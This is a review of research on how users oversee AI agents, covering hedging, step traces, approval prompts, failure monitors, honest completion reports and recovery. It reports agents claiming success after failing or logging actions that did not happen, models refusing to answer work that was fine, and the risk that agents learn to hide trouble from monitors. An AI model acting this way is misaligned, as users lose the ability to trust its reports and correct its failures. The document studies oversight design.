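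This risk is a reason to mark only doubtful answers. A "high confidence" label can lead users to believe that someone has checked the answer, as Warren and colleagues' interviewee did. It may also add little, since adding green highlights to the red ones in the car experiment raised accuracy from 53 to 58 percent, or about two people in a group of 40.

### Hedges that people ignore, dislike or never hear

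Hedging every answer has the same problem as assistant A's constant 70 percent. Users will probably learn to skip the hedges, as they would an alarm that is usually false. An assistant can avoid this by hedging only when its confidence falls below some threshold, and by naming the doubtful detail. A traveller who reads "I'm not sure the return half is refundable" knows what to look up, unlike one who reads "Please verify important information." The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed error would be compared with an unnecessary check.

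People may also prefer an assistant that sounds sure. In the 2023 experiment, first-person hedges lowered participants' willingness to rely on the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant called it "very non-committal". Companies train models partly on which answers people prefer, so a dislike of hedging could teach models to hedge less. Steyvers and colleagues suggest such training as one possible cause of overconfident explanations, but did not test it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research that found that models favour decisiveness over expressions of uncertainty.

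Users do not always show this dislike. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to rely on the system, and the highlights in the car experiment did not significantly lower ratings of the tool. People's preferences also change once they know whether an answer was right. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether it was, trust fell further on average among those who had seen a high-confidence display than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Companies could therefore collect ratings after users learn the outcome, or reward hedges that match a model's accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a training method that improved this match.

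Voice assistants have fewer ways to express uncertainty, because they can't highlight a word and listeners can't glance back at a percentage. But a useful hedge can be short. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the shortest answers had a median length of nine words, and their wording still changed people's confidence. Participants read those answers, so the result may not fully apply to speech. Before a purchase, a voice assistant could say what it is unsure of and offer to check: "I'm not sure this fare is refundable. Shall I check before I buy it?"

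## Showing the agent's steps so that users can check them

If an agent fails to buy the right ticket and does not detect the error, it will not express doubt about the purchase, but it can still show the user a record of its steps, called a trace.

### What current agents show

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems. The systems commonly display the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step, so users can follow them live or read them afterwards. Some systems also let users pause the agent or take over its browser. A few have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise directly while the agent is on a sensitive site such as a bank's.

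Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried nine agents for *When Should Users Check?*. Some listed every step with a link to a screenshot, some showed the agent's activity on the screenshots themselves, and some only replayed the screenshots. Most ran the whole task without asking the user whether the work so far was right.

Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research that operates a web browser, combines nearly all of these displays. It shows an editable plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots, the live browser and a final answer. It also asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

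Displays of an agent's steps rely on users being able to find an error when they can see the process. Feng and colleagues say that visible steps help users identify unsafe behaviour and intervene, but only if the displayed reasoning matches what the system did and the amount of detail is manageable. Even then, the user has to look at the steps and recognise the error.

### Errors that a full trace did not prevent

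*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in three studies of twelve people each. All participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at the same time: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, participant and agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

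Small errors caused most of the wrong results. The agent usually missed recipes because it did not scroll down to the appetisers, although that section's heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed this, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

The wrong results therefore include both errors that participants missed and errors they noticed but could not fix. The study had no comparison group without a trace, so it can't show how much the trace helped. Participants found the text long and repetitive, and some doubted the agent without following up. One noticed that the agent was "not on the official website" for the aquarium but decided to trust it anyway.

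### Shorter summaries

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership wanted no guest passes.

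| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because the sequence "open the aquarium's site, find the prices, compare them" looks just as sensible when the agent has guessed one of the prices. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find.

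The researchers then built a new display around the specification. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
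| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | 0.65 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. The new display saved 41 seconds, and times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the effect size is 0.65 after a correction for the small sample. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, 0.65 means that a randomly chosen catch with the new display would be faster than one with the standard trace about 68 percent of the time. An effect of 0.18 corresponds to about 55 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

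The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the other display and none with the new one. They were more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed with the new display than about the 11 they missed with the other. Programmers who missed defects in an agent's code were similarly confident.

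These numbers are small. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The new display's green ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick, so participants who checked the answer against the list of requirements saw the same mistake there.

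### Editing the plan and checking along the way

A plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, to complete with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed.

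Between 79 and 97 percent of participants who could not edit a flawed plan said they trusted it. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate, and participants' edits made all three sound plans worse on average. Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two currency exchanges in a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. The success rate on that task rose from zero without editing to between 10 and 13 percent with it.

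Even when the plan was high-quality, the agent carried it out wrongly in 235 of 717 cases. For example, a user could approve the plan "Find Friday's morning trains to Leeds, choose one, buy a ticket", and the agent could still select a Thursday train.

Participants could catch some of the agent's errors by checking individual actions. In a trip-planning task, the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. When it ran automatically, 3 to 6 percent of participants got a correct result, compared with 22 to 23 percent when they approved each step. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54 percent with no user involvement and 56 percent with both kinds of involvement.

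He and colleagues think people trusted GPT-3.5-turbo's flawed plans because the plans were clearly structured and covered most of the request. Newer models probably write better plans, but they are at least as good at writing plans with those qualities, so people may also trust their flawed plans.

When users check also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a mathematical model to place checkpoints where they would save the most time, weighing interruptions against redone work. Of 48 participants, 81 percent preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time. An error found at step 4 of 30 leaves less work to redo than one found at step 30. However, the participants' job was to monitor the agent and repair its mistakes, so the time saved depends on users checking the work when the agent stops.

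### Approval prompts

Users often don't check what an agent is asking permission to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading.

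The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for its automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But the decline fits the older research on complacency, and software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit of clicking through familiar prompts.

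Users fail to check an agent's steps partly because approval prompts contain too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

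Plain language does not solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words.

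Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of the seven actions they had not requested. A second group, for whom a model handled some of the routine approvals, approved 46 percent. A third group wrote rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that came back to them. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

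Some of these approvals were probably sensible. At least 84 percent of people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is harder to see why 21 to 48 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling, since that could reveal an empty house, though the trips were not real.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more information leads to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, and both the file name and the recipient look fine.

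Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

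Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") is less certain, and could plausibly range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took half a minute per prompt, twice as long as with the short description, and few users would spend that long on every prompt if almost all the requests were harmless.

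### The agent's account and the result itself

Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their prompts from software that recorded the agent's actual operations, not from the agent's description of them. That description can be wrong, as happened in the first Magentic-UI study when one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

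A trace written by the agent repeats the agent's mistakes. An accurate flowchart of that log would still have shown three items, and so would a specification with a tick beside each one. A user could find the mistake by checking the cart, because its contents came from the shop's website. The Royal Majesty's paper chart and radar map both repeated the same GPS error, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

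For the traveller, a direct view would be her booking on the railway's own site. If the assistant sends a message for her, it would be the message in her sent folder, and if it arranges a meeting, the entry in her calendar. A card in the chat with a train icon and a date is a direct view only if the date comes from the railway. If the assistant fills in the card itself, the card only repeats what the assistant has already told her.

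The browser produces a screenshot, but the agent's software controls when it is taken. Magentic-UI took some screenshots before the page had loaded, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to replace them.

None of these studies compared a direct view with an agent's account in a controlled test, so the case for direct views rests mainly on this reasoning. Making the result available is also not enough. In the cart example, Magentic-UI displayed the live browser beside the log, but the participant still relied on the log. A designer could put the shop's own cart page inside the request for approval, where the user has to look before paying.

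A direct view has other limits. A traveller who sees a Thursday ticket still has to remember that she wanted Friday. The view can also come too late. A message in the sent folder has already gone out, so she needs to see the exact text before the assistant sends it.

Users can't find some errors by checking the result. A user who opened report.csv would have seen the raw invoice rows. But if the agent had added up figures that the user had told it not to use, the file would have contained an ordinary-looking total. To find that error, the user would need a record of where the figures came from, preferably one that software made independently of the agent.

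### When there is no result to look at

Suppose the traveller asks her assistant to summarise what the railway pays when trains are late. She cannot tell from the summary alone whether it is true. The closest she can get to checking it directly is to look at the source of each claim. If the assistant writes that compensation starts after 30 minutes, she can look for that number in the railway's conditions.

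Citations let her check what the summary contains, but not what it leaves out. If the assistant omitted an exception for strikes, every citation could be correct and the summary would still mislead her. Most of the tasks in the second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues required this kind of research, and one participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". Every participant in the third study felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. A participant in the second study added that citations keep users to the sources the agent used, when other sources might disagree.

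The traveller would have to read the conditions herself or search again to find the missing exception. Checking could take about as long as doing the task without an assistant, and she would rarely think it worthwhile.

A record made by software can reduce this work. In the recipe task, a browser could have recorded that the agent never scrolled to the appetisers, which would have shown the user where to look. Smyth and colleagues checked agents' claims of a full review against similar records. But a record of the pages an agent opened can't show that the agent understood them, or that a better page existed.

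The specification's list of assumptions and missing information also helps here, because it shows gaps that users can't see in a finished summary. In these studies, however, researchers prepared the lists by hand. In a product, software would have to write them, and it could miss the strike exception just as the assistant did. The traveller could ask a different assistant to search independently, but if both find the same outdated page, they will give the same wrong answer.

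## Failure warnings and honest completion reports

Few people will spend several minutes checking every task an agent finishes. A monitor, a separate program that scans an agent's behaviour or results for signs of failure, could flag the tasks they should check. This would help users notice some silent failures, but only if they take the warnings seriously.

### How often a warning is right

The share of warnings that are genuine depends on three numbers. If *b* is the share of runs that fail, *h* is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and *f* is the share of good runs that it flags by mistake, then

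share of warnings that are genuine = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this to the warning feature in the earlier booking example, which catches 90 percent of failures and falsely flags 5 percent of good runs.

| Runs that fail | Warnings that are genuine | Failures among runs without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.02% |

This monitor flags 90 percent of failed runs and 5 percent of good ones, so a warning multiplies the odds of failure by 18. If the agent's failure rate falls from 20 to 2 percent, the share of warnings that are genuine falls from 82 to about 27 percent. To keep it at 82 percent, the monitor's developers would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of good runs to about 0.4 percent.

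A warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. The three-minute check described earlier is worth making when the chance of an error is above 10 percent, so the traveller should check after a warning that is right 27 percent of the time and skip the check when there is no warning. If her assistant fails in fewer than about 0.6 percent of runs, fewer than 10 percent of its warnings are correct, and she can reasonably ignore them unless an error would be unusually serious.

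### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting on its warnings. Reliance, used here in a narrower sense than elsewhere, means taking no precautions while the system is silent. Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed failures would reduce only reliance. For example, frequent false alarms give a traveller reason to doubt a monitor's warnings, but not its silence.

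People do not separate the two so clearly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in half the trials. One group had no help, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures but never sounded falsely, and a fourth had one that caught all 40 but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

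| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Average time after a genuine alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely were slower than students with no alarm, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They also did worse with the joystick than the group with the perfect alarm, even when their alarm was silent. They apparently kept watching the gauge during those silences, though they didn't need to because the alarm never missed a failure. Each group had only about eight people.

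Part of the delay may have been sensible. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge before they responded. The students reported a failure after 93 percent of genuine alarms and only 35 percent of false ones. An extra second could be serious for a driver, but a traveller is right to check the railway's site before cancelling a ticket flagged as wrong.

Ignoring the alarm altogether is more dangerous. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues that show when this "cry wolf" effect occurs. Participants running a simulated chemical plant ignored many alarms when most were false and there was no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but began ignoring alarms again when they had more other work to do. A warning should therefore come with an easy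 way to check it, though users of agents are usually busy with something else and may still dismiss it.

### What later research confirmed

People follow warnings more often when a larger share of them are genuine. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022) found this by combining 68 results from eight publications. Schuler's meta-analysis found the same, and also that people check more when the automation performs worse. However, people don't adjust fully. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment.

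In a later experiment, reported in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) also found that false alarms affected reliance, but misses did not affect compliance.

It is less clear that false alarms do more harm than misses overall. In an experiment Schuler describes, student pilots did better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. In the driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable.

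A 70 percent accuracy threshold is a poor basis for deciding how many errors an agent's alarm can make. The figure comes from an influential 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time is worse than none. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65 percent, with a plausible range of 39 to 72 percent. They found no reliable relationship between people's performance and either the false alarm rate or the share of warnings that were genuine.

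### Graded warnings

Safety engineers usually make alarms very sensitive to miss as few problems as possible, so most alarms are false, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Graded warnings that distinguish "possible problem" from "likely problem" might help users save their attention for the likely ones.

The evidence that graded warnings help is weak. Schuler reviews a 1988 experiment with just six participants, in which a four-level warning beat a simple one only when the participants' other task was difficult. In a later experiment with a simulated radar, graded warnings did not make people better at identifying enemy submarines. Schuler's own participants adjusted to an imperfect alarm slightly faster when they had information about how likely it was to be right.

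The wording of that information affects how easily users can interpret it. Schuler cites a study in which 48 physicians had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They succeeded in 10 percent of cases when they received probabilities, and in 46 percent when they received counts of patients. Users face the same problem when a company advertises that "our monitor catches 90 percent of failures", because they still have to work out how likely a warning is to be real. The company could give them that likelihood directly by reporting that "of the last 67 warnings like this, 18 were real".

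### An alarm that watches the agent's behaviour

Kumar and colleagues built CURA, an alarm for an agent that operates a desktop computer. At each step, CURA combines six signals into one score instead of asking the agent how the task is going. The signals include phrases such as "not working" in the agent's notes, the amount of text the agent writes, and how much the next screen differs from what CURA predicts for a successful run. A high score means that the step looks unlike those in successful runs.

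CURA then keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − 0.5)

If every step scored 2, the total would rise by 1.5 each time. The alarm threshold at one setting is about 17, so CURA would sound the alarm at the twelfth step. After a single odd step, the total would fall back towards zero. The method resembles the error accumulation that may explain how drivers notice a drifting car.

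CURA differs from other methods in how Kumar and colleagues chose its threshold. They first set a limit on false alarms, such as at most 10 percent of successful runs. They then started with a very high threshold and tested progressively lower ones on successful runs, stopping when they could no longer show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms would stay within the limit. They needed no examples of failure.

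| False alarm budget | Actual false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, these rates imply about 30 genuine alarms and 19 false ones, so 61 percent of the alarms were genuine. But this agent failed in 20 percent of its runs. If it had failed in only 2 percent and CURA's rates had stayed the same, about 12 percent of the alarms would have been genuine.

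The budget limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many failures CURA will catch. CURA did best when the agent struggled for a long time, catching 61 percent of failures in tasks that involved several applications. It caught 22 percent in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and confidently. An assistant that mistakenly buys a Thursday ticket in six smooth steps would probably not trigger a warning.

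The threshold also stops working when the agent changes. The false alarm rate tripled after Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model. A company that updates its models every few weeks would have to recalibrate the alarm each time. Kumar and colleagues also advise against training an agent to avoid the alarm, because it could learn to hide the signs of trouble while still failing.

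In one experiment, the alarm triggered help from a stronger model instead of a person. The stronger model stepped in on 38 of 70 previously failed tasks, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. Rerunning all 70 with a stronger planner gave the same result. Kumar and colleagues estimate that chance could explain about 13 of the successes under either method, since some tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The comparison suggests that providing expensive help only when the alarm went off worked about as well as providing it on every task.

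### Checking what a tool returns

A monitor can also examine the data an agent receives. Panthi and Abdelfattah built a three-step monitor of this kind (*Outcome Monitors*, 2026).

1. Before deployment, it studies results from runs without faults and records rules that they all obey. A price may always be positive, for example, or one date may never come before another. The paper calls these rules contracts.
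2. During a task, it compares each tool result with the contracts.
3. If a result breaks a contract, it passes the result on with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent may ignore the note.

The monitor was tested on 80 multi-step tasks in which a tool returned bad data without an error message. Across four models, agents completed 10.9 percent of the tasks without the monitor and 28.1 percent with it, so more than two thirds of the runs still failed.

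In a further test, agents did no better with a note that lacked the list of tools than with no note. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Telling these agents that something was wrong apparently helped little unless they were also told what they could do instead.

The monitor was less successful with faults that its rules did not anticipate. It detected about 46 percent of a second set of faults, which Panthi and Abdelfattah based on Wu's record of incidents in a personal assistant. In one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" would belong to the hidden kind.

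The notes can also mislead an agent when nothing is wrong. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five succeeded only without it. The net effect was zero, but a company whose tools rarely fail would get little benefit to make up for the harm.

### Withholding a result that fails a check

Contracts can't catch a wrong number that looks normal. Agents usually reach their tools through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to request data from each other, and an API may ignore part of a request. For example, an agent might ask how many trains to Leeds are direct and receive the total number of trains to Leeds. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports failures of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs, including one count that was 691 times too large.

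SilentGuard runs in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. It relies on the fact that the counts of direct and non-direct trains must add up to the total. If there are 40 trains and 12 are direct, the API should return 12 for direct trains, 28 for non-direct trains and 40 for all trains. An API that ignores the word "direct" returns 40 every time, so the first two counts add up to 80 instead of 40. SilentGuard makes the extra requests itself. If the sum is wrong, it tries once more, then withholds the number and tells the agent that it could not verify it. The agent may report only a number that passed the check. If the agent keeps trying to report a different number, the harness eventually answers that the number cannot be determined.

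Dip and colleagues had seven models count catalogue records through an API that silently returned wrong numbers. They compared several ways of using the same kind of check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

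A warning alone barely helped. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" after a warning cut wrong answers from 70.1 to 18.2 percent, which suggests that many agents had interpreted the warning correctly but gave a number because the task appeared to require one. Allowing that answer without a check made almost no difference, with 73.3 percent of answers wrong.

Error rates also varied among newer models. With a warning and permission to abstain, GPT-5.6 Sol answered wrongly in 2.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1 percent. When the harness withheld the number, neither model answered wrongly in more than 1.4 percent of runs.

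SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. With faults present, 95.8 percent of the seven models' answers were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. On six kinds of fault written after the design was final, SilentGuard let through wrong answers in 24.5 percent of tasks, because some faults keep the sums consistent.

In tests on real APIs, a simpler check, in which the harness rejected names that the API did not recognise, did as well as SilentGuard. The researchers changed the name of one filter in the documentation, so agents asked for a filter that did not exist. Wrong answers fell from 89.8 to 21.0 percent with the name check and to 21.3 percent with SilentGuard. The name check also raised correct answers from 3.5 to 70.8 percent, because an agent that receives an explicit error can look for the right name. API owners could achieve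 the same by returning an error themselves. The name check did not help when the documentation gave the right name but the wrong date format.

CURA, Outcome Monitors and SilentGuard all change what agents do, but none of the papers tested whether users notice more failures. A warning given to an agent may never reach the user. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, only 40 percent of the wrong answers that followed a warning mentioned it.

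### What a completion report could say

Agents often claim success after failing, so a traveller who asks one to book a train should get more than "Your train to Leeds is booked." A more honest report would distinguish five outcomes.

| Status | What the report could say |
|---|---|
| Done and checked | "The railway's site shows your ticket to Leeds for Friday at 8:15." |
| Done but unchecked | "The payment went through. I haven't confirmed the date with the railway." |
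| Partly done | "I bought the outward ticket. You don't have a return ticket yet." |
| Not done | "I didn't buy a ticket. Your card was declined." |
| Unknown | "The site stopped responding after I sent the payment. You may have a ticket." |

An "unknown" outcome needs its own label because treating it as "not done" could lead the traveller to pay twice. "Checked" is only useful if the report lists what the agent checked. The Thursday ticket would pass a check that a ticket exists but fail a check of its date against the day she asked for.

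These labels report whether anyone has confirmed an action, while hedges such as "I'm not sure" describe the model's confidence. An agent can be certain that it made a booking for Friday and still correctly report that nobody has confirmed the booking.

### Who should write the report

If the agent chooses the label, the report will repeat the agent's mistakes, as a trace does. A second model isn't necessarily better. When Kumar and colleagues asked one to judge runs from a single screenshot, it did no better than chance. Dip and colleagues blocked answers that a second model flagged as suspicious. When that model saw only the original result, this left 70.8 percent wrong. When it also had independent evidence from SilentGuard's extra requests, the figure was 6.1 percent.

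The harness is better suited than the agent to set the status, because it records each call and its result. It can require a fresh copy of the booking from the railway before it displays "done and checked". These records don't show whether the traveller wanted the cheapest way to reach Leeds or only the cheapest train. The agent could therefore write the explanation, while the harness sets the status and prevents the agent from upgrading it. This arrangement extends SilentGuard's rule from numbers to whole tasks, and nobody seems to have tested it with users.

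### Objections to completion reports

Completion reports give users more to read, and people stop reading messages that are nearly always the same. The officers of the Royal Majesty overlooked a correct warning for 33 hours on a screen they used every hour. A product could show "done and checked" as one unobtrusive line and interrupt the user only for the other four outcomes. This approach works if those outcomes are fairly rare, which depends on how many results the harness can check.

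Companies might also use the labels to shift blame. Marking every task "done but unchecked" doesn't help customers decide which ones to check. The label is fair only when the product has no practical way to check the task itself. If software can look up a booking in two seconds, leaving that to the traveller saves the company very little and takes her three minutes.

Agents can misuse "unknown" in a similar way. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 percent. But on tasks with no fault, correct answers fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. Evaluators of completion reports should therefore count how often an agent reports "unknown" for work that was fine.

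The most serious objection is that a report can itself be wrong. Dip and colleagues tried a version of their system that repaired suspicious numbers by counting another way and marked the repairs as verified. On the six new kinds of fault, it gave 79 correct answers out of 216, compared with 41 for SilentGuard. It also marked 49 wrong numbers as verified, and a user would have less reason to question these than an unmarked answer.

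A company can't eliminate such errors, but it can measure them by auditing a random sample of tasks under each label. If 3 percent of "done and checked" bookings are wrong, the traveller can decide whether that error rate is acceptable for a £20 ticket or a non-refundable holiday.

### How this compares with Google's guidance

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for designers of AI products, uses the term "background errors" for silent failures in which "neither the user nor the system register an error". The guide warns that user feedback is unlikely to reveal these errors and recommends a dedicated testing process to find them. The warning fits the evidence from chat logs, where users seldom mention failures.

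The guide also says that users can't see these errors, so designers "don't need to worry about how to explain them" in the interface. That is reasonable for a search engine that returns one poor result, but bad advice for an agent that spends money. A product can't explain an error it hasn't detected, but it can report whether it checked the booking.

Google PAIR's advice on visible failures is more useful here. PAIR recommends that designers explain why the system couldn't give a result and offer another way forward. Panthi and Abdelfattah similarly found that agents benefited only from notes that listed alternatives, though people may respond differently.

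According to the guide, when a system hands control back, the user must know what the situation is, what to do next and how to do it. Most of the sample messages in the table above would fail this test. "You may have a ticket" describes the situation but leaves the traveller to guess whether she should pay again. A better report would add a link to her bookings on the railway's site and an instruction to check them before buying another ticket.

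## Recovery: correcting, stopping and undoing

From a warning or an honest report, the traveller learns only that something has gone wrong. Her next step depends on how far the assistant has got. If it has proposed a Thursday train, she can write "No, Friday" and it can propose another. If it is about to pay, she has to stop it. If it has already paid, she needs the railway to exchange the ticket.

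When an assistant has booked a ticket for Thursday and the user writes "No, Friday", the user is making a repair, a turn in a conversation that corrects a misunderstanding or an error. Stopping an agent or undoing its actions is harder, because something outside the conversation has to change. This difference is hard to see in a chat window, because the user types into the same box in every case. The assistant may answer "You're right, I've changed that to Friday" and leave the Thursday ticket unchanged.

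### Repair in earlier chatbots and voice assistants

People often repair conversations with each other by repeating, rephrasing or clarifying what they said. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why this is harder with a chatbot. Users may have no evidence of a misunderstanding. They also don't know how the chatbot interprets their words, so they can't tell which correction would work.

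They showed 203 people pairs of scripted chats and asked which chatbot they preferred. In one scenario, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card. The chatbot then responds in one of eight ways, such as asking the customer to confirm its guess, highlighting the words it did not understand, or passing the chat to a person.

Participants' favorite response was a short list of things the customer might have meant. They ranked handing the chat to a person last when the customer's second attempt worked, but second when it failed. A chatbot that acted on its best guess without showing doubt did poorly overall, and some participants found it rude.

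The researchers scripted whether each repair worked, so the experiment shows which repairs people prefer, not which ones succeed. They also assumed that the chatbot had detected its own low confidence, which does not happen in many silent failures.

*Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces* (Myers, Furqan and colleagues, 2018) reports on 12 people who used a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. When it failed, they tended to guess at another command rather than use the visual aids or recall what had worked before. *Try, Try, Try Again* (Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 50 people, found that users typically changed the details of a request before they changed its key word. For example, if "Plan an event" failed, a user might try "Plan an event tomorrow at 3 PM".

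Today's language models can handle far more phrasings of the same request, so users need less of this guesswork. But an assistant that can find some interpretation of almost any request also gives fewer obvious signs of failure, such as the old calendar's annoying "Sorry, I don't understand".

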